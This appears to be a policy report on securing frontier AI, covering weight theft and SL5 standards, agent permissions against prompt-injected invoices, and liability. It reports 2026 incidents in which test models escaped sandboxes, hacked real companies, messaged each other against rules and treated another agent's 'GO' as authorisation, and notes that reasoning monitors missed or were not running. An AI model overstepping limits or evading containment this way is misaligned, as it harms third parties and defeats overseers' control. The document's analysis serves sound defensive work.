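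The damage from stolen weights depends on the model and how far ahead of others it is. In early December the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened some encryption, though officials added that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. A hostile state with a model that could make such discoveries might read many secrets. For most other models, the thief's advantage fades because anyone can download a similar model a few months later. The strongest exception is a model that can do AI research by itself, because even a short lead could then grow, and this is the main case for which Thiergart and colleagues designed their SL5 standard. Theft would therefore do serious damage for only a few models, and "frontier" is too broad a label for them.

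Timing is the weakest part of the case for an immediate SL5 rule. RAND stated in a 2024 report that SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. In March 2026, a non-profit task force with contributors from leading labs issued a draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which is intended to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

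The task force's design puts the weights in "enclaves", each inside one building and on a network with no connection to the outside world. Only tested and signed code can run there, and a physical limit on outgoing data would slow a theft even if every other defense failed. Several parts of the design depend on capabilities that don't exist yet. AI chips would have to protect the weights even from the computer the chips are plugged into, and chip makers need years to add such features. Nobody can reliably detect poisoned or hostile material in the data the developer brings in. The task force also doesn't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government powers.

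Running a finished model is easier to secure than developing one. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for SL5 data centers that only run trained models, with one-way data links and strict separation between parts of the system. The design could suit a government department with a secret model, but it would not cover training, so a spy could steal the weights before they reached the data center.

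These restrictions would hinder research, but the sources contain no good measurement of how much. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Under the task force's design, training, fine-tuning and research on a model's internal workings would all take place inside the enclaves. An engineer who can now try an idea in an afternoon might have to wait for someone to approve the code. Large amounts of data would move between enclaves on encrypted disks, which could make it impossible to train one model across distant data centres.

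Developers can reduce this delay by giving researchers safer ways to use the weights without copying them. Competition is a bigger obstacle, because a company that accepts the delay alone may fall behind a careless rival. This is a good argument for a legal duty, which would slow all the companies it covers, though not rivals in countries without such a law.

On this evidence, a law could reasonably require SL3 soon, because RAND's list of measures is specific and would take at most a year to implement. Requiring SL5 immediately would effectively ban developing the models covered. A better rule would require SL4 or SL5 for models with particular dangerous capabilities, and oblige developers who expect to build such models to start now on the measures that take longest. RAND gives similar advice about timing to organisations that need to move up several levels quickly.

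### Models whose weights are public

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) describes the Chinese model Kimi K3, which combines sophisticated coding ability with open weights, low cost and a lack of guardrails. No security level applies to such a model after its release because, according to RAND, securing specific copies no longer has any value.

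Nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights have been openly released. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. Moonshot couldn't have done the same for copies of its Kimi K3 model that people had already downloaded.

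The case against open weights is weaker when it rests on present harm. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, by RUSI, a British defence and security institute, observes that most documented criminal use so far has involved closed models. That may partly be because developers of closed models can see and report misuse, while nobody monitors a model running on a criminal's own computer. RUSI expects open models to become more of a problem because they are nearly as capable as the best available models and easier to misuse.

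It also makes little sense to spend heavily on protecting a closed model from states if an equally capable open-weight model is free to download. The EU code reflects this by exempting a model from its security commitments if a more capable one is publicly available. It also ends those commitments for any model once the developer publishes the weights. California's duty likewise applies to unreleased weights.

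These exceptions are sensible, but they make the decision to publish very important. A developer might have to protect a model from theft one day and be free to release it to everyone, including the likely thieves, the next. If the model is dangerous enough to justify SL4, someone should test it for those dangers before its release. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, proposed four kinds of evaluation suited to open models and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

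Developers can also share weights without publishing them. A bank, for example, may want to run a developer's model on its own machines, so the weights have to leave the developer's building. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system from the company OPAQUE that sends the weights encrypted. A separate service releases the key only after the bank's hardware proves which chips and software it is running, and the developer can later withdraw access.

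OPAQUE's public demonstration uses simulated evidence, so passing its 91 tests shows that the software's logic works but not that any real chip is secure. An attacker who has extracted a signing key from the hardware can also produce evidence that looks genuine. That risk might be acceptable for a model a bank uses to sort its mail, but a developer that needs to stop a state from stealing its weights would have to assume that the state can take the chip apart.

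## Identity, permissions and containment for AI agents

Locking a model to approved hardware protects it from theft. An organisation that turns a model into an agent also has to protect its own accounts, and other people's, from what the agent does with them.

### Four terms, on one example

Suppose the furniture retailer's accounts department sets up an agent to handle suppliers' invoices. The agent may read one inbox, draft replies for staff to send, and pay invoices of up to €1,000.

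Authentication means proving who is making a request. When the agent asks the payment system to pay a timber supplier, it presents a digital key that only this agent holds, and the payment system checks the key.

Authorisation means deciding what an authenticated requester may do. For example, a payment system might refuse an agent's request to pay €4,000, and a mail server might let the agent save a draft but not send it.

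Delegation means passing on part of one's own authority. For example, a head of accounts who can pay invoices of up to €20,000 might give an agent a small part of that power for a month. A good record of each payment names both the head of accounts and the agent.

Containment means limiting what the agent can reach if the other safeguards fail. Suppose the agent finds a colleague's payroll password in an old email and tries to use it. The payroll system would accept the request because the password is valid. But if the agent runs on a machine that can connect only to the mail server and the payment system, the request can't reach the payroll system.

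### The confused deputy

Now someone posing as the timber supplier emails the agent a €900 bill with hidden instructions to pay into a new bank account. The sender has no access to the retailer's money and needs the agent to make the payment. If the agent obeys, it uses its own authority on a stranger's behalf, which makes it a confused deputy, the term David C applied to language models in general.

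The payment would pass every check described so far. The agent's key is genuine, the amount is under the limit, and the head of accounts did delegate invoice payments to the agent. The retailer therefore needs safeguards that examine the payment itself.

| Safeguard | Effect on the false invoice | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Permission: the agent can pay only bank accounts in the supplier register, which it can't edit | The payment fails | A false bill from a dishonest supplier already in the register |
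| Permission: each payment must match an order placed by staff | The payment fails | A bill that copies the details of a real unpaid order |
| Approval: before bank details change, an employee phones the supplier on the number already on file | The supplier denies the change | Any fraud that doesn't need new bank details |
| Log: each payment record includes the email that led to it | Staff can trace the loss and look for similar payments | The first payment, which has already gone |

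In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance describes a purchasing agent with broad access to money, email and contracts. In this example, an attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The log looks legitimate because it shows only actions by a trusted account.

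In another of the agencies' scenarios, an employee outside the IT department asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent can write to any file, so it deletes the logs. One remedy is to let an agent do only what both it and the person asking are entitled to do. That would prevent the deletion, because the employee has no right to delete logs, but it would not stop the false invoice. In that case the agent is working for the head of accounts, who is entitled to pay suppliers, and the hidden text has no user account whose rights the software could check.

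### Why a shared service account fails

A service account is an account for a program instead of a person. The quickest way for the retailer to set up the invoice agent is to add it to the service account that the customer service assistant and a stock-ordering program already use. All three would then share one permanent key.

That account needs the combined permissions of all three programs, so the customer service assistant, which reads email from the public, can now pay invoices. Staff can't tell from the log which program made a payment, or for whom. If the retailer suspects the assistant, cancelling the key also stops stock orders, which gives staff a reason to wait. Anyone who copies the key can use it. NIST's *Back to the Future* points out that such keys don't prove identity and often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs.

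Giving the agent an employee's login is no better, because the agent gets all of that person's access and its actions are recorded as theirs. If an agent using the head of accounts' login pays a fraudster, the records show that the head of accounts made the payment. NIST's team describes this as a common pattern, presumably because it is quick to set up.

### What NIST and the allied agencies propose

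NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. It is a programme of work and contains no security requirements. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency will produce voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, support open protocols for agents, and research how agents can identify themselves.

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working examples of security measures from commercial products, has published a draft concept paper on agent identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose applying existing identity standards to agents so that organisations can tell agents from people, manage what each agent may do, link it to the person it works for, log its actions and track where its instructions and data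 came from.

One of the standards they are considering is OAuth, which already lets people give one app limited access to another. For the invoice agent, it could work like this:

1. The head of accounts logs in to the retailer's authorisation server and approves the agent's request for access.
2. The server gives the agent a token, a signed digital pass that sets out what the agent may do and when the pass expires.
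3. The agent presents the token with each payment request.
4. The payment system checks the token and allows or refuses the payment.

The agent receives a token, never the password, but a basic token may still be too broad, since it might simply permit "payments". NIST points to newer extensions that can limit a token to particular actions, or tie it to a key so that a thief can't use a copy. Another specification in development would carry the original authorisation along a chain of agents, reducing authority each time one agent passes work to another.

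The hardest question in the paper is how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need. This is easy for the invoice agent, because paying bills is a narrow job, but much harder for an agent told to find out why a website is slow. Booth and colleagues also leave out agents from outside the organisation, so their project would not help the retailer deal with a customer's shopping agent.

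The allied agencies' guidance, which has no legal force, covers safeguards in more detail. It recommends that developers give every agent its own cryptographic identity, and that organisations keep a register of agents and refuse access to any that aren't on it. Credentials should expire when the job is done. Systems should check permissions at every request, because an approval from last month may no longer be right. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs.

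The agencies also advise using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Paying bills that strangers send by email is hard to count as low-risk, although the same guidance also gives extensive advice on high-impact actions. A cautious retailer would let the agent prepare payments at first and have staff make them.

The Australian agency has since published two short follow-ups. In July it recommended live monitoring, action logs and a way to halt an agent (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). In August it discussed an assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. If the assistant was working through an ordinary customer's account, the booking system had an authorisation fault that a person could also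 have exploited.

NIST has moved more slowly. Galluzzo (2026) counts more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November, the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, had a summary of the responses, an online resource hub and a continuing request for comments. The project is planned to produce a practice guide with worked examples, but neither the guide nor NIST's control overlay for agents existed yet.

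### Models that left their test environments in 2026

Identity and permission controls work only while the agent goes through the systems that enforce them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models under test had broken into real organisations' systems. The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, which involve breaking into a simulated computer to find hidden text. OpenAI and Anthropic had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do, which left containment as the main protection.

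In the most serious case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran code on dozens of its servers and took some private data and credentials, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI (2026) had earlier disclosed that the models used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

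The test machines had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach an internet-connected internal service for installing software. The models found previously unknown flaws in this service and used it to get out of the test environment and to leave messages for each other, although they were supposed to work separately.

OpenAI had warnings in late May, when one team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents, and in early July, when the service crashed. The people who repaired it did not understand what the crash meant, and the tests resumed. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public. OpenAI had software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before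 the models entered Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident.

By late August OpenAI had begun moving risky work to more isolated machines and adding barriers so that one compromised service would not open a path to the internet. It now required staff to monitor the model's reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For the most severe alerts, staff had to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

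Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises that the outside testing company Irregular ran on Anthropic's models. Both companies believed the exercises were sealed, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it, including one at a security company whose infrastructure the model then entered. A third, internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed.

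In July Anthropic judged these events closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, since the prompts had told the models that they had no internet access. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record with clearer signs that its targets were real, and it mostly continued until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns. An organisation therefore can't rely on a model to notice that it is no longer in a test and stop.

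Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. The company has since added software that blocks escape attempts before they run, and moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation. It also asks outside testers to check before each test that the environment is sealed and the exercise can be solved, and to tell the model what it must not touch. An exercise needs to be solvable because agents with an impossible task tend to look for a solution outside the test environment. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from a set that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

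Irregular's open connection also affected the other two companies. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models broke into a real website whose name matched its fictional target. Irregular paused the tests and added safeguards, and OpenAI promised to review how it works with outside testers. According to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Meta said that one of its models had exploited a flaw in a third party's service and that the company was investigating. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's containment and how the company authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

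The UK AI Security Institute had a related problem in tests where it deliberately gave models internet access. It specified which networks the models could attack but not how they were allowed to use the internet, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unsanctioned actions online. The institute is now building network restrictions and monitoring that can block an agent in real time, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

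A routine check of the network settings would have prevented the incidents at Irregular, but not the Hugging Face attack, where the settings were as intended and the flaw was unknown. To protect against unknown flaws, a company needs a second barrier and someone monitoring the first.

These models were instructed to hack something and ran without their normal safeguards, so their behaviour doesn't show that an invoice agent is likely to attack the retailer's bank. In OpenAI's later tests, adding the ordinary ChatGPT set-up could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Limiting the invoice agent to two network connections is still worthwhile because it takes very little effort.

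### Software, user or insider?

The allied agencies hold that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems" and belong under existing security rules. Treating an agent as software has clear advantages, because an organisation can isolate it, restore an earlier version, test it repeatedly and switch it off. But unused permissions are riskier for an agent than for ordinary software. A payroll program does the same thing every month, so a permission it doesn't need may do no harm for years, whereas an agent that gets stuck may try any route open to it, including an old password that staff have forgotten.

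Treating the agent as a user gives it a name, its own credentials, a manager and an entry in the log. But companies give employees more access than they strictly need partly because employees fear being fired or prosecuted, and an agent faces neither penalty. It can also make mistakes much faster than an employee. Its identity is less stable than a person's, since a supplier may replace the model overnight or the agent may create helper agents that exist for only half an hour. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, and the retailer would need to decide this before it could write a sensible access policy.

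Comparing an AI agent to an insider, someone who has legitimate access and may misuse it, describes the confused deputy well. The comparison also suggests useful precautions, such as monitoring and splitting sensitive jobs between several people. But insider-threat programmes also look for debts, grievances and foreign contacts, which an agent doesn't have. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise they were given, so a search for disloyalty would have found nothing.

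Splitting a job between agents is also a weaker safeguard than splitting it between people. The allied agencies suggest that several agents could jointly approve moderate-risk actions. But during the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated because it lacked permission to run code on an outside company's systems. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Some agents did refuse to take part, but two copies of one model are still a weaker check than two employees. At a minimum, software should verify that an approval comes from someone with the authority to give it.

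Of the three comparisons, software is the best starting point, because isolation, narrow permissions and an off switch work whatever makes an agent misbehave. The retailer should also give the agent its own identity, as it would a user, to trace each action. It should monitor the agent closely, as it would an insider, wherever the agent handles money or secrets.

### When a person should approve an action

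Requiring a person to approve every action can be less safe than it sounds. If the retailer receives 150 invoices a day and a proper check takes three minutes, checking them all takes seven and a half hours, so the agent saves almost no work. In practice, the employee will start clicking "approve" without reading. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals send someone login requests until the person accepts one just to stop them.

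Even someone who reads the approval screen may see the wrong information. If the agent writes the summary shown there, a hostile email that influences the agent can also influence the summary. Anthropic had a similar problem with software that reviewed models' reasoning afterwards. The software would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. The approval screen should therefore take the supplier, amount and bank account directly from the retailer's records and the original invoice.

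The allied agencies recommend human approval for actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, and say the system's designers or operators should decide which actions qualify, never the agent. For the retailer, these would be paying invoices from new suppliers, invoices with changed bank details and any invoice over €1,000. If there are eight such invoices a day, checking them carefully takes 24 minutes.

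Small payments are still a risk, because a fraudster who knows the limit can send several bills for €900. A daily cap deals with most of that risk. If the agent can pay out at most €5,000 a day and someone reviews the log every five working days, the retailer can lose no more than €25,000 between reviews. The retailer can reduce that maximum by lowering the cap or reviewing the log more often, without having to approve more invoices.

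Another option is to approve the agent's plan in advance. The agent lists the day's payments, the head of accounts approves the list once, and the payment system rejects anything that isn't on it. An email that arrives after the approval can't add a payment, however persuasive it is. The drawback is that a genuine urgent bill also has to wait until the next day.

Automatic blocking has to replace human approval for agents that work faster or longer than anyone can follow. The test runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the company reviewed 141,006 runs in its first search. No team could have approved every step. Software can halt the agent when it attempts a suspicious action and alert a person, who then has one decision to make.

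## Who is responsible when an AI system's security fails

Spending caps and approvals limit how much the retailer can lose to false invoices, but someone still has to bear the loss when one gets through. The retailer, the company that sold it the agent and the model's developer could each have done something to prevent that loss.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility here means the duty to act, for example by restricting an agent's permissions. Accountability means having to answer to customers, a regulator or a court for what happened. Liability means having to pay for the damage.

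Responsibility, accountability and liability often fall to one party, but they can also fall to different parties. Suppose hidden instructions in an email make the retailer's assistant send customers' records to a stranger. An IT contractor was responsible for limiting the assistant to one customer's record at a time, but never did it. The retailer is accountable for the leak and has to explain it to its customers and the data protection authority. The company that sold the assistant is liable because it agreed in its contract to cover customers' claims after any such leak.

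In what looks like a similar case, a Meta AI model broke into another company during a test. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" by its outside tester, Irregular, according to SHOOTonline's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). Irregular was responsible for keeping the test contained, and Meta had to answer a US senator's questions. It is still unclear who, if anyone, owes the hacked company money.

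An AI company can be held accountable before it is found liable. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a group of state attorneys general demanded an explanation from OpenAI, although no court had found that it broke the law. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced the demand.

### The developer, who can change the model

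Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and argued that companies developing such models "bear the responsibility of doing so safely" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Many experts also hold developers responsible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. On nearly all of these risks, the experts gave developers of general-purpose models a median responsibility score of 4 or 5 out of 5, while the people affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3.

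The argument for the developer goes like this:

1. An AI-specific weakness is in the model.
2. Only the developer can retrain the model.
3. One improvement protects every product built on the model, while thousands of deployers would each have to protect themselves.
4. Customers can't inspect the model, so they can't judge how weak it is.

The weakness may be in the model, but the size of the loss depends on what the model can access. For example, an assistant that has no access to money can't be tricked into paying a fraudster.

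Deployers can fine-tune a developer's model, and anyone can alter a model with open weights. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes that when a customer removes a model's safeguards, liability should move from the developer to the deployer or user. That seems fair, provided the developer can show that the safeguards worked before the customer removed them.

The best part of the argument is that improving the model protects every product built on it at once. However, improvements have so far reduced prompt injection without eliminating it, so each deployer still needs some defenses of its own.

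Customers know less about an AI system than its developer does, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that they understand best how they will use it, and therefore what happens if it fails. The developer usually can't tell whether a customer has connected its model to a stock list or a bank account.

The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues asked about AI risks in general and defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. The experts want developers to do a lot, but the survey didn't ask them who should pay for a false refund.

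Bonta's lawsuit is also an unusually easy case for this position. OpenAI trained the models, designed the tests, turned off the safeguards and ran the machines, so it was both developer and deployer. A ruling against OpenAI would give little guidance on who is responsible when a retailer buys access to a model and connects it to its own bank account.

### The deployer, who chooses the data and permissions

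The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, makes the strongest claim for this side. Its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) gives every agent an "Agent Owner", who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and can't delegate that accountability. The invoice agent's owner would presumably be the retailer.

Much of the technical advice supports the same conclusion. Like David C, Rich Harang of the chip company Nvidia advises designing systems on the assumption that the model is vulnerable, according to SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025). David C also endorses a rule from two software developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model reads text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then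 do only what the retailer would let a stranger do.

The argument has these premises:

1. No developer can make a model that resists every hostile message.
2. The deployer decides what the agent can reach, and so how much a successful attack costs.
3. The deployer chose to use an agent and benefits from it.

The evidence suggests that no model resists every prompt injection attack. But the success rate of attacks on the best models fell sharply during 2026, so developers can still do a great deal to reduce the risk.

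Deployers often have less control over permissions than this argument assumes. A retailer that buys a finished mail assistant can only use the settings its provider included. Harang and David C are addressing whoever builds the system, which may be the provider. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) criticizes AI developers for often leaving security to end users who can't fully assess the risks. It recommends ready-made protection instead, such as secure sandboxes that a programmer can add with a simple command.

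An owner's instructions may not be enough to keep an agent secure. In the case studies in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people could get agents to destroy files or use up computing resources against their owners' interests. Both the owner and the developer benefit from the agent, since the developer is paid for every use.

A dispute from April 2026 shows how users can be left with all the responsibility for security. The security company Ox Security studied the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. It found that a hostile website could get an AI coding assistant to rewrite the file that lists which tools to start, and so run the attacker's command. In one product, Windsurf, this happened without the user clicking anything. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic’s MCP vulnerability* (2026), Anthropic, LangChain and Microsoft all replied that the behaviour was expected.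 This leaves programmers responsible for protecting a file they may not know exists.

### Sharing responsibility by contract

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, wants companies to divide the work of securing an AI system among themselves. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) splits the system into five layers and calls for exactly one accountable party for each component. The framework's reviewers included employees of Google, Amazon, Anthropic and Meta.

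In CoSAI's example of a chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection, the model's developer is accountable for how easily the model is fooled and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud platform is accountable for keeping its customers' systems apart, and the application's developer for input checks and access controls. The deployer must decide which data the chatbot may access and prepare for incidents. The Cloud Security Alliance had already divided 247 control objectives among five roles in a similar way.

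The case for this approach has four premises:

1. An AI system consists of separate parts.
2. One party controls each part better than anyone else.
3. These companies understand their products better than a legislator does, so they can divide the work sensibly in their contracts.
4. With the work divided in advance, nobody wastes time after an attack arguing about whose job it was.

A single loss can result from failures in parts that different companies are responsible for. In CoSAI's example, the data leaks only if the input check misses the attacker's message, the model follows it and the access controls are too loose. Each company can truthfully say that the leak would not have happened if another had done its job.

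Control isn't always clearly divided. CoSAI's own table marks accountability for retrieved documents as "Shared" when the customer builds its application on a rented platform, which breaks the rule of one accountable party. This exception matters because retrieved documents are a main route for prompt injection.

Contracts reflect the parties' bargaining power as well as their knowledge. A furniture retailer usually has to accept a large supplier's standard terms, even if those terms give the retailer work it can't do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sensibly suggests that naming a customer as the owner of a system shouldn't by itself make the customer responsible for layers it can't control.

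The claim that such a list saves time after an attack is convincing, and is a good reason for every company to have one. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a customer whose address leaked hasn't signed one and still needs a claim against someone. CoSAI acknowledges that its framework doesn't assign liability and leaves that to law and contracts.

### The state, when the attacker is another state

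Anthropic wants government help to protect the most powerful models. In its strongest form, the argument goes further and makes the state responsible for the defence:

1. The most capable states can defeat any protection a company can afford.
2. Only a government has spies, legal powers to vet staff thoroughly and ways to punish another state.
3. The theft of a frontier model harms the whole country as well as the developer.

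A developer is responsible for attacks that good ordinary security would have stopped, even when the attacker is a foreign state. If a foreign agency steals the weights by guessing a password, the developer can't blame its own government. The developer is excused only for attacks that such security would not have stopped, since no company may be able to keep out the most capable states.

Governments have information and powers that companies lack, and the US government has begun to share some of what it knows. In July 2026 it announced the Gold Eagle Initiative, which uses frontier AI to help government and business share information about threats and how to fix them, according to an article in National Law Review. Companies still have to act on the warnings they receive to protect the servers they run.

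The harm a theft does to the country is a good reason for public help, but it's also a reason to demand more from developers. A company that bears only part of the damage will tend to spend too little on prevention.

Investigators may also need months to identify an attacker, and may never be sure. If blaming a foreign state ended a company's liability, any company with a leak would have a reason to blame one. So the government should be responsible for warnings and for help that only it can give, while the developer keeps its ordinary duties.

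That still leaves victims who can't realistically collect anything from a foreign government. A pooled fund, which *Where Intention Goes* suggests, could help them. The paper cites the American vaccine injury fund, where about 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. An AI fund could likewise pay people before anyone has proved which company or country was at fault.

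### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes giving responsibility to whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk. That party differs from one AI system to another.

Suppose the retailer's agent receives 10,000 hostile messages a year, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs €5,000. The 100 successful attacks would cost €500,000 a year. The developer can halve that loss by spending €50,000 per customer to improve the model. The retailer can cut it by 90% by spending €100,000 to tighten the agent's permissions.

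| Measure | Cost | Remaining loss | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fix | €50,000 | €250,000 | €200,000 |
| Tighter permissions | €100,000 | €50,000 | €350,000 |
| Both | €150,000 | €25,000 | €325,000 |

Fixing the model as well as tightening permissions leaves the smallest loss, but it saves less after costs than tightening permissions alone. Once permissions are tight, the model fix costs €50,000 and prevents only €25,000 of further losses.

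This result depends on how much of the loss tighter permissions can prevent. Restricting an invoice agent to paying registered suppliers might well prevent the full 90%. An assistant that writes letters to customers must be able to write almost anything, so permissions can restrict it much less. If tighter permissions still cost €100,000 but prevented less than 40% of the loss, the model fix alone would save the most. Between 40% and 80%, doing both would save the most, and above 80%, permissions alone would.

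Always giving the duty to the developer would therefore lead to the worse remedy for the invoice agent, while always giving it to the deployer would make the company using the letter-writing assistant bear losses it can do little about.

The calculation assumes that the two measures work independently and counts only the retailer's own losses. The model fix might be worth adding if the calculation included harm to the retailer's customers, or if the developer could spread the cost over enough of its own customers to bring it below €25,000 each.

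Liability affects whether anyone takes these measures. If the developer had to refund every loss, the retailer would have no financial reason to spend €100,000 on permissions. But a developer that never had to pay would have less reason to improve the model.

The best general rule on this evidence is that whoever sets the permissions should be responsible for tightening them. The retailer sets them if it builds its own agent, and the provider sets them if it sells a finished product with fixed settings. Developers should have to reduce the attacks that permissions can't contain and tell customers how often those attacks succeed.

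### The EU's rules

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them resistant to attack. Deployers have a much lighter duty, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. They must take suitable measures to use these systems according to their instructions, but they don't have to anticipate that someone might hijack an agent and use it for something else.

This division can still work if the provider writes good instructions. If the instructions prohibit giving a credit-scoring agent access to a bank's payment system, the bank has a legal duty to follow them. If they don't mention permissions, the bank may have no specific duty to limit them, even though it controls them. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. Neither rule applies to the retailer's mail assistant, which isn't high-risk, and ETSI's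 fuller duties for operators are voluntary.

The AI Act also doesn't specify who must compensate victims. The Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims easier, but announced its withdrawal in February 2025, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* explains that liability therefore still rests mainly on national laws, including those that implement EU directives.

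The most important of these is the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), it covers products that reach the market after that date, although a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under it. An older AI product updated every month could therefore come under the new rules fairly soon.

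The Directive imposes strict liability, so a victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software and AI now count as products. According to Reed Smith, poor cybersecurity or a failure to supply security updates can make a product defective, and the manufacturer can't exclude its liability by contract. *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues, 2026) adds that courts can consider a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act when deciding whether a connected product was defective.

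Victims can also sue the maker of a defective component, as Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Product Liability Reform* notes, so a model's developer may have to pay for damage caused by someone else's product. An outsider would normally find it very hard to prove that a model is defective. The Directive makes this easier by improving access to evidence and creating presumptions that a manufacturer has to rebut, according to HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*.

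These are big changes, but they won't help with many AI security failures. The Directive compensates individuals for death, injury, property damage and the loss of data they don't use for work. Purely financial losses and leaks of private information don't qualify on their own. A family whose home assistant obeys a hidden instruction and deletes all their photos may have a claim. The retailer that pays a false invoice has no claim, and neither does a customer whose address leaks, although data protection law may help the customer. The UK has kept its old regime while its Law Commission consults on reform.

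### "Reasonable security" in the United States

The United States has no general federal law that sets security standards for all private companies. Lawsuits there often depend on whether a company took reasonable precautions. The *Porter v Chime Financial complaint* (2026) is typical, though it concerns an ordinary data breach and not AI. It accuses the company of failing to take "adequate and reasonable measures" to keep intruders out and of skipping standard, readily available steps.

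American judges sometimes decide whether a precaution was reasonable by comparing its cost with the loss it would probably have prevented. By that test, the retailer in the example would struggle to defend loose permissions, since spending €100,000 to tighten them would have prevented €450,000 in losses. It could more easily defend tightening permissions without also paying for the model fix.

What counts as reasonable security also changes as attackers become more capable. The National Law Review article describes an attack in which one person used AI agents to do in under 72 hours what would once have taken weeks. Taking a month to install urgent patches may now look careless, even if it looked careful a few years ago. The article advises any company that develops or uses AI to keep a register of its AI risks and a plan for incidents. This is lawyers' advice and doesn't bind courts, so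 a company that follows it could still lose a lawsuit.

### Contracts and insurance

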